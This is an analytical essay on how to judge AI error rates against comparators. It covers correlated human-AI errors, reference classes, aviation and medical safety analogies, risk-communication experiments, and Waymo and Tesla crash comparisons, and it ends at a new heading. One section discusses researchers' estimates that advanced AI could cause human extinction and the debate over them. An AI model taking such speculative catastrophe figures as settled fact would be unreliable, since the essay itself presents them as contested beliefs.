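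Choosing models for their differences modestly reduces errors when the models vote on answers. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models from 20 providers write by measuring how well a compression program could shrink pairs of their responses together. They chose groups of five models that wrote as differently as possible. In majority votes on ten benchmarks, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose models were similarly accurate. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models differ so little.

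### Radpour's case for an imperfect checker

A person and an AI might have less in common than two models do. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this possibility to defend AI systems with high error rates. Radpour was responding to a test of laboratory safety whose designers called current models unsafe because they did not identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the test treats the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, a hazard gets past both of them only 6% of the time:

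0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

This is the chain formula with two steps, and it gives a good reason not to reject a tool for its error rate alone. A language model doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, so it may notice things that a tired person overlooks.

But the 6% is correct only if the misses are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, of which the person misses 200 and the AI misses 300. If the AI catches all 200 that the person missed, nothing gets past the pair. If the AI's 300 misses include all 200 of the person's, the AI adds nothing. The same two miss rates are therefore compatible with a joint rate anywhere from 0% to 20%:

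| Overlap between the misses | Correlation | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI catches everything the person misses | −0.33 | 0% |
| Independent | 0 | 6% |
| Some overlap | 0.3 | 11.5% |
| The AI misses everything the person misses | 0.76 | 20% |

Some overlap seems likely because some hazards are hard for anyone to notice. Radpour gives the example of static electricity building up, which a person cannot see and which is probably missing from the description the AI receives.

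Even with complete overlap, the pair would be no worse than the person alone as long as the person stays equally careful and acts on correct warnings. The danger is *automation complacency*, in which people check less carefully because they trust a system that is usually right. If the misses stay independent, the pair does worse than the person alone when:

person's new miss rate × 0.3 > 0.2

The person would have to miss more than two-thirds of hazards instead of a fifth, which is a very large fall in attention. If the AI missed less than 20% of hazards, no fall would be large enough. Radpour's argument is therefore robust on these assumptions.

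Complacency can break the assumption of independence. Suppose the researcher stops looking for hazards and checks only the AI's warnings. The researcher then catches the 70% of hazards that the AI reports and misses the other 30%, so the pair also misses 30%, compared with the 20% that the researcher missed alone. If the errors were independent, the pair would do worse than the researcher did alone only once the researcher's miss rate rose above two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.3, that threshold falls to about 44%.

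Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on whether people act on the AI's warnings, and calls uncritical trust in a wrong answer the most dangerous case. Radpour still expects an AI adviser's errors to remain largely uncorrelated with lapses in human attention. That may be true at first, but people can learn from experience when they no longer need to check.

Evidence from medicine suggests that such teams can reduce errors, though by less than they would if their errors were independent. Radpour cites clinical research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% after doctors began using AI support. That is a 45% reduction, whereas an independent checker that caught 70% of errors would have reduced them by 70%. The comparison is rough because the AI in the clinics may have been less accurate than the one in Radpour's example. The research also followed groups of patients over time,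 so other changes may have affected the error rate.

An AI adviser can also introduce its own errors, which Radpour's calculation leaves out. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians could reject the model's advice, but more than half of its harmful recommendations still appeared in their final notes. Radpour treats an AI's false warnings mainly as an inconvenience, which is reasonable when the AI points out hazards in a laboratory but not when it recommends treatment.

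A laboratory could measure the overlap instead of assuming it, by running the AI on hazards that staff are known to have missed and counting how many it catches. To test for complacency, it could place harmless imitations of hazards that the AI fails to report among ordinary work, and count how many staff find while using the AI. The pair's miss rate is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of the AI's misses that staff also miss, whether or not the errors are independent. If the AI misses 30% of hazards, and staff who find 80% of hazards by themselves find only half of those the AI misses, the pair misses 15%. That is better than the 20% that staff miss alone, but two and a half times Radpour's figure of 6%.

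## Choosing what to compare AI with

A team of laboratory staff and AI that misses 15% of hazards looks like an improvement over staff who miss 20% working alone, but it looks reckless compared with an airline. Measuring the team's errors more precisely would not settle which comparison to use.

### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is the group of cases whose frequency people use to judge a particular case. Every case belongs to many such groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies themselves give no basis for choosing among the groups. This is called the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice is sensible because a narrower class fits the case better, but it is hard to follow because a narrower class also contains fewer events.

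Airline safety has the same problem. IATA publishes accident rates for many kinds of airline, and ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* gives the rate for airlines outside IATA. The last column shows how many times less safe a chatbot with a 4.8% error rate would look in the naive comparison:

| Reference class, 2025 | Accidents per million flights | Naive ratio |
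|---|---|---|
| Airlines based in North Asia | 0.16 | 300,000 |
| IATA member airlines | 0.72 | 67,000 |
| All airlines | 1.32 | 36,000 |
| Airlines outside IATA | 3.09 | 16,000 |
| Turboprops worldwide | 4.08 | 12,000 |
| Airlines based in Africa | 7.86 | 6,000 |
| Turboprops of airlines based in the Commonwealth of Independent States | 64.86 | 740 |

The rate for a very narrow class can be unreliable, as the last row shows. That row's rate comes from four accidents in about 62,000 flights, and the rate for the same class in 2024 was zero.

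Suppose a passenger boards a jet of an African airline that belongs to IATA. The flight counts both as an IATA member's jet flight, for which the accident rate was 0.70, and as an African airline's jet flight, for which it was 3.59. A rate for African IATA members' jets alone would fit the flight better. But African airlines had only two jet accidents in 2025, in about 560,000 flights, so that rate would be based on two accidents at most.

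The classes also overlap, which can mislead. Turboprops had four times the accident rate of jets worldwide, but only about one and a half times the rate among IATA members, so much of the worldwide difference probably comes from who flies turboprops and where, rather than from the aircraft.

None of these classes includes *general aviation*, which covers private flying, flying lessons and most other civil flying outside the airlines. In the United States, general aviation has had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in recent years. If an airline flight lasts two hours on average, this rate is about 100 times that of the airlines. People who want AI to be "as safe as flying" nearly always mean airline flights.

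Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to *credences*, or degrees of belief, which don't avoid the problem because a reasonable person still has to decide which facts should determine them. Hájek's answer was to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. A flight then has one chance of an accident given that the airline belongs to IATA and another given that the airline is African, rather than a single chance.

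*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who has a lot of data and predicts many probabilities at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, but not to solve it for an individual case. For example, the developer of a popular chatbot could check that its predicted error rates are right on average for older users, for questions about medicines and for questions in Spanish. An older user who asks about a medicine in Spanish would still have several error rates to choose from.

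### Five comparators for an AI system

An analyst deciding whether an AI system's errors are acceptable should compare them with what would happen if the system were not used. That alternative doesn't have to resemble the system. To predict the errors, though, the analyst needs cases similar to those the system will handle.

Suppose a health service is considering a chatbot that answers questions about medicines at night, and that two of every 1,000 answers are dangerous. The other figures in this table are also invented:

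| Comparator | Dangerous outcomes per 1,000 | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The safest industry | 0.001 | What to aim for in the long run, and whose safety methods to copy |
| The best expert | 0.5 | Whether to send a caller to the chatbot or to a specialist who is available |
| A typical professional | 3 | Whether the chatbot should take over from the pharmacists who answer the phone now |
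| The tool it replaces | 6 | Whether to switch from the present search page |
| No help at all | 40 | Whether to offer the chatbot to people who would otherwise guess |

The chatbot is 2,000 times worse than the safest industry and 20 times better than having nothing in its place. A company selling it will want to quote the bottom row of the table, while a critic will want to quote the top row. The health service can more easily resist both if it first writes down what it is deciding.

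"No help at all" is the easiest comparator to misuse, since some users would have found help elsewhere. Using the chatbot instead of the best expert adds 1.5 dangerous outcomes per 1,000 questions, while using it instead of guessing prevents 38. The chatbot therefore does harm overall only if more than 96% of its users would otherwise have reached the expert. If guessing led to only four dangerous outcomes per 1,000 questions, the threshold would fall to 57%.

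When an AI system will do a professional's job, it is natural to compare it with a typical member of that profession, but the people it replaces may not be typical. If a chatbot replaces night pharmacists who are better than average, the number of dangerous answers could rise even though the chatbot gives them less often than the average pharmacist does.

Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Their expectations matter, especially for systems they can't avoid. But if a health service kept the chatbot switched off until it made only one dangerous error per million answers, some callers would have to guess in the meantime, and guessing leads to 40 dangerous outcomes per 1,000. The aviation standard is easier to defend where waiting does little harm and a failure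 could kill people who never agreed to use the system.

### Medicine and the jumbo jets

Doctors were already arguing about comparisons with aviation in the 1990s. The best-known example is Leape's 1994 paper *Error in Medicine*, which used a study of an intensive care unit to estimate how reliable hospital staff were. Staff performed an average of 178 activities per patient per day and got 1.7 of them wrong, so they were right about 99% of the time. Leape wrote that aviation and nuclear power would not tolerate a 1% failure rate, and quoted W. E. Deming, an expert on quality control, on why even 99.9% might not be good enough. Deming calculated that at that level, O'Hare airport in Chicago would have two unsafe landings a day and the postal service would lose 16,000 pieces of mail an hour.

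Leape's 1% is a rate of errors, which aviation does tolerate. *On error management* reports an average of two errors per flight in early cockpit audits of more than 3,500 flights. That is slightly more than the number of errors per patient per day in intensive care. These similar rates don't show that the hospital is as safe as an airline, because the observers counted different things and 29% of the hospital's errors could have caused serious or fatal injury. Leape also knew that most errors do no harm, because staff intercept them or the patient's body copes with them.

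Leape's second comparison used deaths. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that treatment injured nearly 4% of patients, and that nearly 14% of those injuries were fatal. If the whole country was similar, 180,000 Americans a year died partly because of such injuries. Leape equated this to three jumbo jet crashes every two days. Other writers took up the comparison. The People's Pharmacy, for instance, equates deaths from medical mistakes to a crash "every single day of the year".

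The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The 180,000 includes deaths from injuries that nobody could have prevented. Errors caused 69% of the injuries in the New York study. If they caused the same share of the deaths, the total would be about 124,000, or roughly one jumbo jet a day.
- Leape wrote that people died "partly" as a result of their injuries. Some were already very ill and might have died soon anyway, while most airline passengers would have lived for years.
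- The national figure assumes that one state in one year was typical.
- A count of deaths leaves out the people whom hospitals saved.

The last weakness is also the main problem with a later version. Berwick and Leape (1999), in *Reducing errors in medicine*, imagined a pilot who tells passengers that they have a 97% chance of arriving without significant injury and that the chance of a serious error is 6.7%. "Would you stay aboard?" they asked, and doubted that anyone would. But leaving hospital can be far more dangerous than missing a flight, because the patient may die of the disease.

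Leape still had a good reason to choose jumbo jets, because the comparison made the total number of deaths visible. Newspapers report a crash because hundreds of people die together, but patients die one at a time in 5,000 places. Leape's total implies about three deaths a month at each place, few enough for staff to regard every death as an isolated event.

Publicity about such totals also had political effects. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, published a report on medical error. Leape, Bates and Berwick (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?*, recall that the report's death figures came from studies nearly a decade old but were new to the public. Congress soon held hearings, and government agencies were told to carry out the report's recommendations. It is not known how much the comparison with jumbo jets contributed to this response.

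The more useful part of Leape's article is about how to prevent errors. Hospitals expected staff never to make mistakes and blamed them when they did, which encouraged staff to hide errors. Leape wanted hospitals to design the work so that errors were less likely and easier to catch, for example by putting bar codes on medicines. This advice is just as good even if the error rates of hospitals and airlines can't be compared.

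### Research on comparing unlike risks

People don't judge a risk only by its size. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) aims to explain how the public responds to hazards, and Sacramento State's *Honors 101* lists the characteristics that Slovic found important. People dread a risk more if it is involuntary, hard to reduce, unfairly distributed or able to kill many people at once. Hazards also seem worse if people don't know them well, for example because they are new or have delayed effects. Experts, students and members of civic groups rated 30 technologies on nine such characteristics, and they put nuclear power at or near the bad extreme on all of them.

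Multiplying probability by harm leaves out characteristics such as whether people chose a risk and whether they can control it. Kasperson et al. (1988) point out that most people have a much broader idea of risk than this calculation. Some of these characteristics are good reasons to treat two risks differently even when the calculation gives the same result. A driver chooses to drive and controls the car, whereas a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects had no say in its use.

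In the 1980s an American trade association asked for a manual to help managers of chemical plants explain their emissions to neighbours. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the neighbours to find them. The AI examples are additions:

| Rank | Comparisons in the manual | AI example |
|---|---|---|
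| 1 | The same risk at two times, a risk and a standard, or two estimates of one risk | A model's error rate before and after an update |
| 2 | Acting and not acting, two solutions to one problem, or the same risk in two places | A clinic with and without the model |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source of a harm and all sources of it | Errors on a normal day and after a faulty update |
| 4 | Risk and cost, risk and benefit, or two causes of the same harm | Overdoses due to the model and to bad handwriting |
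| 5 | Unrelated risks | A chatbot's wrong answers and airline accidents |

In the manual's example of a bad comparison, a manager tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. The audience will take this to mean that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive have lost the right to object to the plant. Telling mothers that the emissions are safer than peanut butter, which can contain a natural poison, may be even worse.

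The ranking was based on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) were the first to test it, in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* They asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's example statements. The judgements did not correlate with the predicted order, and people rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well.

Slovic, Kraus and Covello replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) that the test had used only one scenario, in which nobody was angry with the plant. They expected unrelated comparisons to do worse in a hostile town. For *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003), Johnson repeated the test with more than 200 people in New Jersey, added a scenario with a conflict, and found that the ranking failed in both scenarios.

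Slovic and colleagues had also suggested that the unrelated comparison did well because it was worded modestly, as only some perspective on the size of the risk. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, tested this by adding "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" to the comparisons. Ratings did not get worse. The manager was presumably making the comparisons to lower people's estimates of the risk, but they did not do so significantly.

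Sandman has since conceded that later research doesn't support all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stands by its advice on the worst comparisons. The experiments give little support even for that advice, though people answering a questionnaire about an imaginary factory may be more patient than people who live beside a real one. The experiments also measured only people's reactions to the comparisons, and a comparison people like can still mislead them.

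### Conveying size and arguing for acceptance

Slovic and colleagues distinguished between using a comparison to convey the size of a risk and using it to argue that people should accept the risk. In an experiment, 117 people acted as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos for a school. All learned that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 per million. Some also saw a table of larger risks, such as 11 per million from eating peanut butter every day, and read a defence expert's opinion that the asbestos was no cause for concern. A third group also read another expert's criticism of the table.

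| Information | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| With the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| With the comparisons and the criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the company look much better, but the criticism completely cancelled their effect. Johnson (2002) repeated the experiment in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* and found both effects again, but much weaker. People's existing beliefs about risk mattered more than either the comparisons or the criticism.

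The critical expert accepted that the risk might be very low, and objected mainly to the argument for acceptance. In general form, that argument is:

1. People accept risk A.
2. Risk B is no larger than risk A.
3. Therefore people should accept risk B.

The conclusion follows only if the people who bear B benefit enough from it, agreed to it about as freely as they agreed to A, and have no safer way to get the same benefit. The asbestos failed all three conditions, since it did nothing for the children that another material could not do, and they had not chosen it. A statement such as "this chatbot injures fewer people per use than driving" leaves out the same conditions.

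The reverse argument, that people should refuse B because it is larger than a risk they refuse, needs the same premises. Suppose an operation kills 2% of patients and the disease kills 10% of those who go without it. People would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing, but the operation is still the better choice. If a drug works equally well and kills only 0.5% of patients, the operation becomes a bad choice, although its risk hasn't changed. A favourable ratio of benefit to risk also doesn't justify operating without the patient's consent.

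### Would anyone board a plane with those odds?

The reverse argument is now common in debates about whether AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison refers to Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI under control and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

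Surveys show that many researchers share such views. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Sandle reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

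These percentages are degrees of belief, while IATA's 1.32 accidents per million flights is an observed frequency. IATA based its rate on 51 accidents, but there are no past cases in which advanced AI did or did not destroy humanity from which to calculate a similar rate. It is also unclear which reference class to use. The risk looks small if we group advanced AI with earlier new technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, but large if we group it with cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one.

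Experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI vary far more than aviation accident counts do. ICAO's and IATA's counts differ by a factor of 1.7. In a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the middle 90% of estimates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of almost 400,000.

How a question is asked can matter almost as much. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey, mentions a study in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before estimating the risk of extinction. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question. Seeing unrelated risks first may therefore have changed the number that people now compare with plane crashes. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that the lower answers aren't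 necessarily more accurate. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to everyone else's or slightly higher, so careful thought doesn't seem to lower the estimate sharply.

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues themselves write that AI researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, because the researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

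But a lack of data is a weak objection to the plane analogy. A new type of aircraft has no accident record either, and regulators keep passengers off it until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. If its engineers thought it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on board, nobody would let it carry passengers just because the engineers had no statistics. Even if AI researchers overestimate the risk a hundredfold, a 10% estimate would imply a true risk of one in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

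The analogy also holds despite the difference in units. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, while a passenger's risk covers one flight. Someone who flew once a week for ten years would reach a total risk of 10% if each flight had about a one in 5,000 chance of killing them. That per-flight risk is still about 1,200 times IATA's fatality risk for 2025.

The analogy is much weaker on the alternatives to taking the risk. A passenger who refuses to board is safe and loses little. A company that stops building AI may leave the risk in place if its competitors carry on, and a world that stopped would give up whatever advanced AI could do for medicine and science. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The chance of disaster also depends on what developers and governments do in the meantime. However, AI looks worse than the plane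 on consent, since a disaster would also kill people who never agreed to take the risk.

Another problem with Noetel's version of the analogy is that it compares a single possible event to a steady loss. It converts forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 into a risk 4,000 times that of commercial flying, and compares this to five Dreamliners (large Boeing jets) crashing every day. At Noetel's figure of 150 airline deaths a year, that is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 330 per aircraft. Everyone could see and investigate daily crashes, whereas the catastrophe the forecasters had in mind will probably never happen, and nobody could learn from it if it killed everyone. The two may average the same number of deaths a year, but they call for different precautions.

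Noetel's survey also asked about benefits and alternatives without referring to aircraft. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. These answers are better evidence of what people would accept than their refusal to board a hypothetical plane. However, the second question assumes that a ten-year delay would make AI ten times safer, and nobody knows whether it would.

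## Matched comparisons in driving and medicine

In a *matched comparison*, AI and people face the same tasks or conditions, and researchers score both on the same outcome. The most developed examples involve driverless cars. American companies that operate them must report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes how far its cars have driven.

### How Waymo matches its cars with human drivers

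*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same four areas. It is the company's newest peer-reviewed study. Waymo's safety page extends the count to 271.3 million miles by June 2026, using a slightly simpler method. Both take Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, and human crashes from police records.

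A fair comparison of crash rates per mile must count either crashes or crashed vehicles on both sides. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's records give the second kind of rate, because they count each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with the 1.9 would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it was, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers.

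Location makes a larger difference. On Waymo's page, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Comparing Waymo's cars in San Francisco with human drivers in Phoenix would give a reduction of 66%, instead of the 90% from comparing them with human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo excludes motorways from both its own and the human crash rates, and it weights the human rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there.

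The peer-reviewed study also matches the hour and the day of the week. Between midnight and 4 a.m., people crash two to five times as often as average on weekdays, and up to six times as often at weekends. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), those hours account for only 1.5% of human mileage, while the share for Waymo's fleet is about four times as large. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove in the same places at the same hours as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. This adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be between 69% and 75%.

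The two sides also need the same severity threshold. Companies have had to report even scrapes, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death.

Even some injury crashes are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes on Waymo's page would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may vary by location. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons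 slightly less favorable to its cars.

### Results for each level of severity

| Crash outcome | Reduction over 127 million miles, with 95% interval | Waymo's crashes in 271.3 million miles | Crashes expected from people | Reduction over 271.3 million miles, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% (77% to 88%) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 86% (80% to 93%) | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
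| Serious injury or death | 90% (78% to 100%) | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page. The intervals in the last column account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so they leave out any error in the 32%. Only the first column of results adjusts for the time of day, so the difference between the two columns isn't a trend.

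The result for injuries has been very stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study that found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles. The result for serious injuries is based on three crashes. With that count, the fleet's long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, but even 8.8 is far below 58.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to judge separately, and Waymo doesn't try to. If human drivers on the same streets would be in two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, they would be in about 5.4 over Waymo's mileage. A fleet with half the risk would be in two or three. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also be in three or fewer about 21% of the time, so a count of three would be only weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer. Waymo has already published human rates for fatal crashes, which will make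 it harder to pick a flattering benchmark later.

The results for some types of crash are also uncertain. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. They did best in injury crashes at intersections, with 15 against 404 expected. Rear-end crashes were only 48% fewer than expected and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The other driver probably hit the Waymo in most of these, because a separate study, reported by Streetsblog USA (2026), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people do.

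### Independent checks and criticism

That separate study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for missing reports, whereas IIHS cut the driverless count. Its researchers read the reports from all companies, discarded duplicates and events that were not real crashes, and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash. The answer was yes for only 22% of 736 crashes.

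Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes while operating without a driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, making Waymo's rate 68% lower. IIHS used judgement in reading the reports, but it would have had to wrongly discard about 139 of Waymo's crashes for the rates to be equal. If anything, the method may favour people, since real drivers often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

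The results varied by city. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable to the police. For injury crashes, which leave less room for judgement, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

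IIHS counted the crashes itself but relied on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors Cruise and Zoox, and it considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. This comparison can show that intersection crashes make up an unusually small share of a fleet's crashes, but not that the fleet is safe, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix.

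Another criticism is that the matching doesn't fully account for speed limits. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek article about the IIHS study, reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Low-speed crashes injure fewer people. Weighting by district doesn't fully correct for this difference, because one district can contain both slow and fast streets.

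The same article reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles empty, so often nobody is inside to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is good evidence that the cars crash less. But a passenger might prefer a rate per mile with someone aboard. If half the miles are empty, Waymo's injury rate per occupied mile is about 1.34, which is 64% below the human rate instead of 82%.

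Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The claim is therefore limited to those roads, and is little evidence of how the cars would perform in a snowstorm or on a farm track.

A Streetsblog USA headline calls the human standard "way too low", because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. We can still estimate the effect of excluding drunk drivers. If they caused a third of the serious crashes and drove hardly any of the miles, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to about 39, and Waymo's three would still be 92% fewer. Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes little difference. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re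 found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models.

This evidence supports the conclusion that Waymo's service, including the remote staff who advise its cars, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets, but it doesn't extend to driverless cars in general.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for making such a comparison. The recommendations grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, which means a study of crashes that have already happened. The checklist doesn't prescribe a data source or a statistical method.

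The first recommendation, to make crash and exposure data compatible on both sides of the comparison, covers most of the matching steps above. Under the checklist, researchers who can't remove a bias should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated cars look worse. They should also report uncertainty, describe exactly which vehicles and roads they studied, and document their decisions well enough for someone with the same data to repeat the work.

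Another recommendation is not to extend results from minor crashes to severe ones, since the two can have different causes. Waymo's reductions grow with severity, from 68% for crashes worth reporting to the police to about 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries. But another system could avoid many minor crashes and still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system averages a million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes over the same distance and the second has 50% fewer.

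Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies that develop driverless vehicles, four of them for Waymo, so the checklist does not come from a neutral group. Its lead author also led Waymo's time-of-day study. But the other authors include researchers from IIHS and several universities, and the checklist advises underestimating safety when in doubt, which would hurt a developer more than help it.

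### How the mix of roads creates an advantage

Comparisons for driver-assistance systems have often been much less closely matched. These systems steer and brake, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Vehicle Safety Report* for the second quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot in use, against an American average of one per 702,000 miles. The average crash rate is about 9.5 times the Autopilot rate, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, while the average covers every kind of road.

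To isolate the effect of the roads, suppose an assistance system makes no difference to safety. Let people drive a share *f* of their miles on motorways, and let streets have *r* times the crash rate of motorways. If drivers turn the system on only on motorways, then:

apparent advantage = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

Waymo found that across 50 American urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on motorways. This difference can make a driver-assistance system that has no effect on safety look protective if it is used only on motorways but compared with human driving on all roads. If a third of human miles are on motorways, the human rate of fatal crashes would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.3 = 1.87 times the system's, so the system would seem to prevent 46% of fatal crashes. If one in ten of the system's miles were on streets, it would still seem to prevent about 39%.

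*r* may be higher for crashes in general. At *r* = 5, the same system would seem to prevent 73% of crashes. But streets would need nearly 14 times the crash rate of motorways for the mix of roads alone to produce a 9.5-fold advantage, so it is unlikely to explain all of Tesla's figure.

A mismatch in crash severity can add to this effect. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles in IIHS's study, while Waymo's page lists a human rate of only 1.06 per million miles for crashes in which the driver's own airbag deploys. The two rates come from different samples, so their ratio of 3.8 is rough. A company that counted only airbag crashes for its own cars and all police-reportable crashes for everyone else would look safer by roughly that factor. Combined with the difference in roads, this would make a system no safer than human drivers look about seven times as safe (1.87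 × 3.8).

Drivers also choose when to turn assistance on, perhaps more often in clear weather and light traffic. They prevent some crashes by taking over, so even a well-matched figure would describe the driver and the system together. The best comparison would use the same model of car on the same motorways in similar conditions, with assistance on and off.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

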